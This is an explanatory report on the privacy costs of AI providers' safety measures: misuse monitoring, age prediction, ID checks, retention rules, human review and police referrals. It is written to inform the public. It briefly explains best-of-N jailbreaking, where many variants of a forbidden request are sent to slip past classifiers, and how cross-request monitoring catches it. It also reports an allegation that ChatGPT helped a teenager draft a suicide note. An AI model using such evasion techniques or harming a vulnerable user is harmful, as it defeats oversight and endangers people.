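# The surveillance costs of safety measures in deployed AI systems

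## What does it mean for a safety measure to have a surveillance cost?

Companies that run AI chatbots scan conversations for signs of planned harm, estimate which users are children, and ask some users to prove who they are. These safety measures need information about users, and they usually leave a record. The surveillance cost of a measure is the harm that collecting and keeping this information can do to the people it covers, most of whom have broken no rule.

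A mistaken age check shows how a safety measure can have a surveillance cost. OpenAI runs software that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, though the company concedes that "Age prediction is not perfect." According to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a new estimate can move an adult's account into a version for teenagers, even if the user gave a date of birth when signing up. The account stays open, but ChatGPT limits violent or sexual role play, gore and some other material. To get the adult version back, the user sends a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both to Persona, an outside firm that checks identities. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate.

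OpenAI announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would estimate users' ages and might ask for ID. 404 Media, in *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, linked the plan to a series of lawsuits over teenage suicides, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, who allege that ChatGPT helped him draft a suicide note and urged him not to talk to adults. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), called asking for ID "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". He wrote that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and that when a user's age is uncertain, it treats them as under 18. This rule misses fewer teenagers but requires more adults to prove their age.

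### Three families of measures

In misuse monitoring, software and people check users' messages to an AI system and its replies for breaches of the provider's rules. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this does not yet stop all misuse. Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are therefore now standard for the most advanced models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models. A classifier is a program that scores a message or conversation for a given kind of harm. A high score can produce a flag, which leads the provider to block the conversation, keep it longer or have an employee or contractor read it. Altman's examples of what might reach a human reader were threats to someone's life, plans to hurt others and a massive cybersecurity incident. The resulting record is the conversation itself, with a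 score and perhaps a flag attached.

Age assurance covers any method of establishing a user's age, whether by predicting it from behaviour, estimating it from a face or verifying it from a document. It is meant to keep minors away from material that could hurt them, which in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) includes depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges and content promoting unhealthy dieting. Prediction uses data the account already produces, such as its usual hours of activity and the general topics its user discusses. The user does not have to supply anything new, but the provider ends up holding an age estimate that the user never gave it. Submitting a selfie or an ID creates a new record.

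Identity verification establishes who a user is. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asks some users for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also ask for a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists the aims as preventing abuse, enforcing the company's rules and meeting legal obligations. Verification makes a ban harder to evade, because a passport is much harder to replace than an email address. The check leaves behind images of the user's document and face, tied to their account.

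Software that matches a selfie to an ID photo typically turns each face into a face template, a numerical description that it can compare with other images. The template is separate from the photograph, so deleting the photograph does not necessarily delete the template.

Two companies usually share the work of verifying users. Data protection law distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. Anthropic calls itself the controller of its users' verification data, meaning that it sets the rules for use and storage. In an earlier version of the same page, it added that Persona processes the data under its instructions. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic's staff can open them through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. A user may therefore deal only with Anthropic and still depend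 on the security of a firm they did not choose.

### Four kinds of cost

The most familiar surveillance cost is exposure in a breach. Intruders can steal, and insiders can leak, anything a company or its contractor stores. How much there is to take depends largely on the retention period, which is how long the company keeps a record before deleting it. Some of the damage is hard to repair, because people can't change their face or date of birth the way they can change a leaked password.

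Data that a company collects for one purpose can also be used for another, including by the state. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to share personal data with government authorities when the law requires it, or when the company determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms or the law. Anthropic promises not to share identity data for marketing or anything else unrelated to verification and compliance, but it makes an exception for valid legal process. A court may therefore order the company to hand over a passport photo that someone submitted to unlock a feature.

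The third cost is a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech or searches because they think someone is watching. Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) that uncertainty about confidentiality leads some users to withhold details or avoid the subjects on which a chatbot could help them most, such as health or legal trouble. Others say too much because the exchange feels private. Providers can't easily measure self-censorship from their own records, because the logs don't include questions that users decided not to ask.

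Finally, a measure can wrongly flag people or shut them out. A false positive is a harmless user or conversation wrongly marked as dangerous, under age or on a register such as a sanctions list. Even a small error rate affects many people when a service is large. A hypothetical check that misjudged one adult in a hundred would misclassify a million of every hundred million adult users. Correcting an error can also require more data. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor has to provide further personal details to fix the mistake, which is a central complaint in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

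Other people lose access altogether. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* has instructions for users in Italy whose accounts the company deactivated because they missed a compulsory age-check deadline. Anthropic does not accept digital driving licences, photocopies or temporary paper IDs, so a person with a genuine government document can still fail verification.

Reducing one cost can raise another. For instance, deleting an ID image early limits what a thief could take, but it may leave a user with less evidence when appealing a failed check.

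### Why chatbot conversations reveal so much

How serious these costs are depends on what the records contain. People tend to type a few words into a search engine but tell a chatbot the circumstances behind the question. Christakis contrasts a search for "symptoms headache nausea" with a message from someone who has had both for three weeks, has kept it from a wife already worried about her mother, and cannot afford a specialist until next month. The chatbot encourages such detail by replying sympathetically, keeping the conversation going and sometimes remembering earlier exchanges.

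Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as mental health support, often told the systems things they would not tell another person, because the exchange felt private and free of judgement. But HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not protect these chats as it protects clinical records, and a litigant can subpoena them. Altman has argued that the law should protect conversations with AI much as it protects those with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for serious misuse. Users seem to share his concern, as more than 80% of respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

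In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) measured what people disclose to ChatGPT. They collected complete chat histories from more than a thousand consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model labelled 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. Users rarely stated their age or gender outright, but they mentioned their work, studies, habits and moods while asking for help with something else.

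The researchers then removed the messages in which users had openly described themselves and asked the model to guess each user's country, gender and age from the rest. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, where 1 is perfect and always giving the most common answer would score 0.26 and 0.52 respectively. It did worse on age, scoring 0.51 across four brackets and placing none of the 59 users aged 45 or over correctly. This was a general-purpose model working from text alone, so the result is little evidence of how accurate OpenAI's own age prediction is, since that also uses account activity. But it does show that users' messages can still reveal a good deal about who they are after explicit self-descriptions are removed.

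The same study compared ChatGPT logs with search logs for 212 Indian participants who had also donated their Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT logs gave the best guesses at age, education and voting preference, while search logs did better on gender, religion and income. The two kinds of record were roughly comparable on these six traits, which complicates Christakis's claim that they differ in kind. But his argument rests on people telling their fears and family circumstances as part of one narrative, which a test of demographic guessing does not measure.

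*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found personal health information in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations from the same four-country donation project. The conversations came from paid volunteers, about two-thirds of them men and few over 45, and a language model labelled the data, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. Conversations about mental health can be especially revealing. The real ones analysed in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) disclosed, on average, about nine of the 21 personal attributes the researchers looked for.

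### Safety data and commercial data

Providers had reasons to store conversations before safety became one. Safety data is what a provider collects or keeps to prevent harm, such as classifier scores, flags, age estimates and images of IDs. Commercial data is what it collects or keeps to improve and sell the product, such as conversations used to train the next model or signals about a user's interests used to choose advertisements. ID images are fairly easy to classify as safety data. Anthropic, for example, says that it does not train models on identity data and uses it only for verification and its legal and safety obligations.

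A stored conversation is harder to classify, because the same text can serve all these purposes. OpenAI groups prompts and uploaded files under the heading "Content". It may train models on this material unless the user opts out, and it also monitors it for misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the US on its cheaper plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the current conversation can influence which advertisement appears, as can past chats and saved memories, depending on the user's settings. Advertisers do not see the conversations, and OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health. The age estimate also has a commercial use, because OpenAI uses it to decide which accounts should see no advertisements.

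The wording of privacy settings adds to the confusion. Christakis found that providers use "improve" for several activities, including training new models, analysing how the product performs and building the classifiers that detect abuse. Providers can usually still use conversations for safety after a user opts out of training. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, also allows it to use flagged conversations for model improvement even if the user has opted out. The policy gives safety purposes for this training, namely better detection of harmful content, enforcement of Anthropic's rules and safety research.

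Purpose also affects how long data is kept. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted chats from its back-end systems within 30 days. If users allow training on their chats, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

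This overlap makes it difficult to apply data minimisation, the principle that a company may collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. A provider that has several purposes for keeping a conversation can still justify keeping it after one of them has lapsed. The overlap also affects how much of the surveillance cost is due to safety measures. If a company would store a chat anyway so that the user can return to it, misuse monitoring adds the score, the flag, a possible human reader and, for some chats, a longer retention period. Most of the record would still exist if the monitoring ended. An identity check is responsible for far more of the data it collects, because a chatbot doesn't need a copy of a user's passport to answer questions.

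## How do AI companies monitor for misuse, and what do they keep?

A microbiology student might ask ChatGPT how to keep a dangerous bacterium alive in the laboratory, and someone planning an attack could send the same words. OpenAI's software has to classify the message while the student waits for an answer, and each step can add to the record OpenAI keeps.

### Scoring the message

AI companies collect some user data before any check for misuse begins. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in June 2026, the company collects the text of each message, the time it was sent, the IP address and browser used to send it, and the device's name, operating system and identifiers. It estimates a general location from the IP address. It also collects the account holder's name, contact details and date of birth, plus payment details for paid plans. These details can suggest that two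 accounts belong to the same person, which can help a company keep banned users out.

The same policy allows OpenAI to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, so software can scan the student's message even if the student has done nothing suspicious. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching among the company's tools. Hash matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal images. OpenAI uses it against child sexual abuse material, drawing on images identified by its own child safety team and by Thorn, a US non-profit organisation. Because hash matching catches only material that someone has already identified, checking a new question about bacteria requires software that can interpret it.

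For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI monitors messages in two stages. Small, fast classifiers first pick out the messages that concern the subject. OpenAI calls these classifiers "high-recall", meaning that they miss few relevant messages, though they usually pick up many harmless ones too. A larger model called Safety Reasoner then reads the selected messages and applies the company's written policy. A microbiology student's messages will probably trigger the small classifiers often, and Safety Reasoner is used to distinguish coursework from a threat. This closer reading takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

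Anthropic trains versions of Claude as classifiers that check conversations in real time. Christakis describes another technique, hierarchical summarisation, in which the company condenses individual exchanges into a summary of an account's activity. Such a summary can expose an automated influence operation whose individual messages look harmless. It also reveals more about a person than a classifier score does, because it describes their behaviour over time and not just in one conversation.

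OpenAI's developer documentation is more explicit than its consumer policies about the records that scoring creates. OpenAI tells developers that its monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, as well as data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. The retention section of its Europe policy gives no separate period for ChatGPT users' scores.

### From a flag to a human reader

When its automated tools find a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or stops the model from answering. It may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, and it bans people only in "a very limited set of circumstances". A chat that no classifier flagged can still reach OpenAI's reviewers if someone it was shared with reports it.

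The student might see a refusal, rephrase the question and forget about it, but the flag can last much longer. Under Anthropic's retention limits, a conversation flagged in 2026 could stay on file until 2028 and its safety scores until 2033. Christakis gives an operational reason for keeping scores that long, which is to check whether a classifier has begun to fire more or less often. But in 2030 the company could still have the score showing that a student's chat triggered a biological weapons classifier, and no longer have the text showing that it was coursework.

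OpenAI sets no such limits in its Europe policy. If it bans content or an account for breaking its rules, it may keep the data longer, for an unspecified period, to protect its services from fraud and abuse. OpenAI promises to remove a user's phone number 30 days after they permanently delete their account, but this promise does not cover accounts it disabled for a violation. Keeping the number makes a ban harder to evade, but someone banned by mistake may be unable to clear the record by deleting their account.

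OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. Authorised employees and outside service providers, who work under confidentiality obligations, can access ChatGPT content. OpenAI says they may view it to investigate abuse or a security incident, to answer a support request or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, or to improve its models. The last reason does not apply to users who have opted out of training, but a person can read other users' conversations even if they were never flagged. OpenAI also sends selected content to contractors for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label examples for use in developing models.

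OpenAI says on a help page that it logs all access to user content and limits access to people who need it. These controls can deter an employee from browsing out of curiosity if someone checks the log. OpenAI does not say on that page what reviewers write down about a case, how long the company keeps their notes or whether a user can see them. This omission is significant because a reviewer's judgement that someone seems dangerous may be more damaging than the message that prompted it.

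Google and Anthropic separate a chat from the user's account before a person reads it. Christakis points out that a conversation can still identify its author through names, unusual facts and the events it describes. Zaman and Garimella's experiment, in which a model guessed users' traits after explicit self-descriptions were removed, supports his point. When the purpose of review is enforcement, the company must also be able to reverse the separation to find the account and ban it.

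The reviewer may close the case, or the review may lead to a warning, a ban or, if OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, a referral to the police. Users rarely learn how far their conversation got in this process. Christakis notes that providers refer to "some chats" or "a limited number" of staff without specifying when a particular chat is reviewed.

### What five providers keep

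Christakis's study is the broadest comparison of these rules for consumers. Between 1 and 23 February 2026, he collected the privacy policies, terms, help pages, settings screens and product announcements of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The study covered adults' typed conversations in the ordinary consumer versions and left out voice modes, business contracts and developer access. He found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations.

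In the table below, the retention rules for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies' current pages, including OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's page on consumer data. The details for Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and for human review at Anthropic, come from Christakis and date from February 2026. "Not given" means his tables on training and human review contain no figure.

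| Provider | Ordinary retention | Flagged or reviewed chats | After the user deletes | Who may read | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Until the user deletes the chat | Longer for banned content or accounts, with no stated limit | Up to 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Authorised staff and service providers | Still monitored; copy kept for up to 30 days for safety |
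| Anthropic (Claude) | No fixed period; de-identified data for up to 5 years if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for flagged chats, disputes and legal duties | Human reviewers, after separation from the user's ID | Not used for training; no stated exemption from flagging |
| Google (Gemini) | Saved while "Keep Activity" is on; up to 72 hours when it is off | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | Reviewed copies remain | Human reviewers, after separation from the account | Not used for training; monitoring details not given |
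| xAI (Grok) | Not given | No separate period disclosed | Not given | "Authorized personnel" | Deleted within about 30 days, unless needed for legal, compliance or safety reasons |
| DeepSeek | Not given | No clear period disclosed | Not given | Authorised personnel, when necessary | No such mode noted |

In Christakis's summary, the three-year retention period for reviewed chats applies only to Google, and the seven-year period for safety scores applies only to Anthropic. Christakis also describes Google's period as lasting up to three years after the user deletes a chat. In the wording he quotes, Google states that reviewed conversations "are not deleted when you delete your activity" and are kept for up to three years, without specifying when the three years begin. Either way, when a user clears everything from Gemini, any copy that a reviewer has seen remains in a separate dataset that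 the user cannot reach.

The numbers in the table are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. Anthropic's seven years looks severe partly because Anthropic published a figure, while an undisclosed period may be shorter or indefinite. Christakis treats this lack of disclosure as a finding in itself, since people who can't tell how long a record is kept can't judge what is safe to type.

Temporary chat modes also protect users less than the name suggests. Christakis found that these modes generally keep a chat out of the visible history and out of training, but still allow short-term storage and access for security and abuse prevention. OpenAI can keep a copy of a temporary ChatGPT chat for 30 days, and may keep it longer for safety or legal reasons. Much the same limit applies to an ordinary chat that the user deletes at once. Temporary mode also keeps the chat from being used in the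 model's memory of the user or in training later models, but it offers little extra protection against a reviewer or a thief during those 30 days.

User feedback can also extend storage. If a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. A court order overrides any deletion promise in the table, as happened to OpenAI in its dispute with *The New York Times*.

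In Christakis's comparison, only Gemini prominently warned users about human review, with Google telling them not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". OpenAI now has a similar sentence near the end of its help page on consumer data, where few people are likely to see it before they type. Christakis welcomes the candour of Google's warning but argues that it cannot replace the company's duty to protect what people enter. European data protection authorities have taken the same view of ChatGPT, saying that a company may not use its terms to pass responsibility for compliance to its users.

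### What a study of policies cannot show

A privacy policy sets out what a company allows itself to do, but the company might rarely use a broad right it reserves, or its staff might break a narrow rule. Christakis says he did not audit what happens inside the companies. His method could not show how many messages the classifiers flag, how many of those a person reads, how many of the readers work for contractors, or whether deleted chats disappear on time.

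The companies' published policies do not fully describe even their own rules. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. OpenAI alone relied on at least six separate policies to govern users' chats. The paper found that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default and that some kept them indefinitely, but that the policies often lacked essential information. Its findings on training agree with Christakis's, but this is weak evidence of what the companies actually do, because both studies relied on what the companies chose to publish.

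Stronger evidence would have to come from inside the companies: counts of flags and human reviews, samples from access logs, or an outside auditor's test of whether deletion works. Without those counts, a user can know that a human might read a conversation but can't tell whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

### Business and developer accounts

The student's question would be recorded differently if it reached the same model through an employer or another company's app. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business or ChatGPT Enterprise, its plans for organisations. It saves the chats until the user deletes them, though the owner of an Enterprise account can set a retention limit of 90 days or more. OpenAI warns that administrators of a business account may be able to access a member's content, so employees may have more reason to worry about their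 own IT department reading their chats than about OpenAI staff doing so.

Developers usually reach the models through an API, a connection that lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on this data unless the customer has agreed. It keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if keeping them is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

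API traffic is hard to monitor because one developer's account may carry messages from thousands of people. In 2025, OpenAI's API documentation asked developers to send a stable identifier for each end user with their requests. It recommended first hashing the username or email address, which means computing a code from it that doesn't show the original. The identifier lets OpenAI connect one person's requests and act against that person instead of cutting off the whole app. It also gives OpenAI a history of requests from someone who may not know that the app uses OpenAI's models.

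Some customers can avoid most of this storage. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, under which it does not store prompts or answers after replying. A looser arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps content out of the monitoring logs but lets customers use features that store data for other reasons. Customers under either arrangement become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

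Zero data retention does not turn monitoring off. Automated systems still check each request as it passes through, and OpenAI can still refuse to answer. The storage is not always zero either. OpenAI's exceptions include the following:

- **Suspected child abuse images.** OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier detects a possible case, the company keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent abuse material.
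- **Features that need storage.** Several API functions, such as file uploads and saved conversations, are not eligible. They can keep data until the customer deletes it.
- **Caching.** To answer repeated prompts faster, OpenAI may hold encrypted numerical data computed from a prompt on the machine that processed it, for up to 24 hours.
- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models and particular customers if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It notifies the customer in writing, and may then store and read content that its classifiers flag.

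OpenAI also offers Private Retention, which stores customer content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure for automated checks and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. "Zero data retention" thus describes the usual treatment of prompts and answers, under certain conditions, and some trace of an exchange may still exist.

### The 2026 dispute over the most capable models

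Misuse checks that discard each request once it passes can't detect patterns across requests. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that this was too risky for its strongest models. It began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero data retention and even when they used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

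Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. A classifier that checks only one version at a time may miss the attack, but it is easy to recognise when the near-copies are viewed together. State-sponsored espionage and data extortion can also be spread over many requests.

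Anthropic paired the rule with limits on access. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. The rule did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

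Many business customers objected to the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because of their privacy obligations, and that Microsoft had restricted its internal use. A law firm, for example, would have had to let a supplier keep its clients' confidential information for a month, and the supplier's staff might, in some circumstances, read it.

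OpenAI responded to the same problem with a different design, Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026). The customer stores the conversations on its own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the risk but does not see the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

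Two weeks later, Anthropic changed course. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials, and sends its flags to the customer. The customer's staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The company said it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers. Many had told it that their own staff had to review the flags, because rules on legal privilege or confidential financial information restrict who may see the material.

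The 30-day rule is still the default for the models on Anthropic's current list, *Covered Models*. The company added Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November 2026. While the new system rolls out, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic may withdraw this arrangement, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic under it.

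Anthropic is right that software cannot compare requests that no one has kept, but this doesn't show that the AI company must keep them. Both companies' new designs separate the question of whether requests are kept from the question of who keeps them. It is less clear how well the designs work, because neither announcement reports how much misuse the system catches compared with ordinary retention. Sending flags to the customer is a good defence against a rogue employee or a thief using stolen credentials, but a poor one if the customer's management is behind the misuse. OpenAI's version partly addresses this by giving OpenAI a signal it can act on, though OpenAI must then decide whether to cut off a customer without seeing what the customer wrote.

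Personal accounts have no equivalent of either system. A bank using Claude Fable 5.2 may be able to keep the logs itself, hold the keys and have its own staff review the flags. When a person describes a medical problem to the same model on a personal plan, Anthropic holds the conversation and can keep it for two years if it is falsely flagged. This difference doesn't depend on how sensitive the conversation is. Large customers could refuse to buy until the terms changed, and won a concession in less than three months. An individual user can delete a chat or stop using the service, but has no contract to negotiate.

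## When do police and courts get to see conversations?

People outside an AI company can obtain a user's conversations in three ways. The company can choose to report the user to the police, which is called a referral. A government agency can legally demand the conversations, for example with a search warrant. In a civil lawsuit, a court can order the company to keep conversations and show them to the other side, even if the people who wrote them are not involved in the case. Judges normally approve search warrants and settle disputes over evidence, but nobody outside the company has to approve a referral.

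### OpenAI's referral policy

OpenAI announced its policy on police referrals in August 2025, partway through *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about users in mental distress. The company sends the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI may tell the police. OpenAI said it would not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

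The announcement angered many people, and Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected their objections. Several feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis more dangerous. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would prevent swatting, in which someone makes threats while posing as another person so that police raid that person's home. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes and owe their clients confidentiality. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, had less sympathy for the critics and thought the policy was a predictable result of blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did.

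heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, a German news report, asked whether OpenAI scanned every conversation and which country's police it would inform. OpenAI had not replied when the article came out. Its privacy policy has since answered the first question by allowing monitoring of any content on the service.

Some critics predicted that public and government pressure would expand the policy. It expanded within weeks, when Altman wrote that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm seemed imminent. OpenAI later added an option for adults at risk that doesn't involve the police. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user can name a friend, relative or carer whom OpenAI may notify if its software and reviewers detect signs of serious trouble.

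### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, two months before OpenAI published the policy, its software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager. The messages described scenarios involving gun violence, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026). Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that employees discussed alerting Canadian police, but that OpenAI banned the account without doing so.

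Ann O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, later explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. From what OpenAI could see at the time, she wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. OpenAI has not published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether its reviewers read them correctly.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself.

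The ban had not kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered that she had used a second account only after the police released her name. O'Leary told the minister in her letter that OpenAI passed this account to the police when it found it, but she did not say when Van Rootselaar opened it or what Van Rootselaar wrote there. The failure to keep out a banned user is one of the better arguments for identity verification.

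Solomon summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that the meeting had disappointed him. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders, periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems, and further work on the referral criteria with the Canadian government. She also disclosed that OpenAI had already loosened those criteria "several months ago". Reviewers no longer needed to see a target, a means and a time for the violence. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

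If the rules changed before the attack, as her wording suggests, OpenAI could have found the case by reviewing old bans. It agreed to review past cases only in March 2026, when Altman promised Solomon it would. The company can do this only if it still has the conversations, which is a safety argument for keeping flagged chats longer than ordinary ones.

Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that Altman apologised to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. Unlike O'Leary's account of the decision, the suit alleges that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws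 on *The Guardian*. The allegation is based on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, and no court has tested it.

### Present thresholds and known referrals

OpenAI's reviewers send the more serious flagged cases for deeper investigation against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones. Since 28 April 2026, OpenAI has said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is broader than in August 2025, when OpenAI said that it "may" refer a case and specified "serious physical harm".

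The first count came on 30 October 2026, when OpenAI said that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company did not say which countries' police it had told, how many cases led to charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but did not commit to including referral counts by country.

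OpenAI also announced measures that don't involve contacting the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence.

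A few referrals have become public through arrests. One began in March 2026, when a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went, and wrote of waiting for her in a gym car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to local police. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, the South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said that he did not own the guns he had described. Even so, he had a named target, a place and a date, so this case was much clearer than most angry messages.

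A Brazilian case is harder to assess. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer's conversations with ChatGPT, and the FBI alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested the farmer. They allege that for two months he had used the chatbot to plan the murder of his son, who was eight, and attacks on the police. He spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked the replies that could show whether he was inventing a story or whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

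Anthropic's privacy policy sets a looser condition. Since 10 September 2026, it has allowed Anthropic to share personal data with police if the company believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The harm does not have to be imminent. The policy describes what Anthropic may do, and the company could apply a stricter test in practice.

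*‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's referrals. On 26 September, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read and reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. She faces a felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings. According to the sheriff, she later said that she used AI like a "diary". She made the threat only to Claude, so the sheriff's office would presumably never have seen it without Anthropic's report. One question her case may raise is whether a statement to a chatbot is a threat to anyone or a private thought that the software happened to record.

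In other cases, Anthropic itself was the target. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, relays a report in *The San Francisco Standard* about a man who told Claude in August that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the police the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counted at least nine police reports by the company that year about threats to its staff and offices, five of them over messages to Claude. The company gave the police users' identifying information even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

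A business that receives a threat can reasonably call the police without proving that the threat is real. But in these cases the company reading the conversation is also the possible victim, so its reviewers have more reason to report a doubtful message than if it named a stranger. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published who makes the decision, what threshold they apply or what happens to conversations that fall below it.

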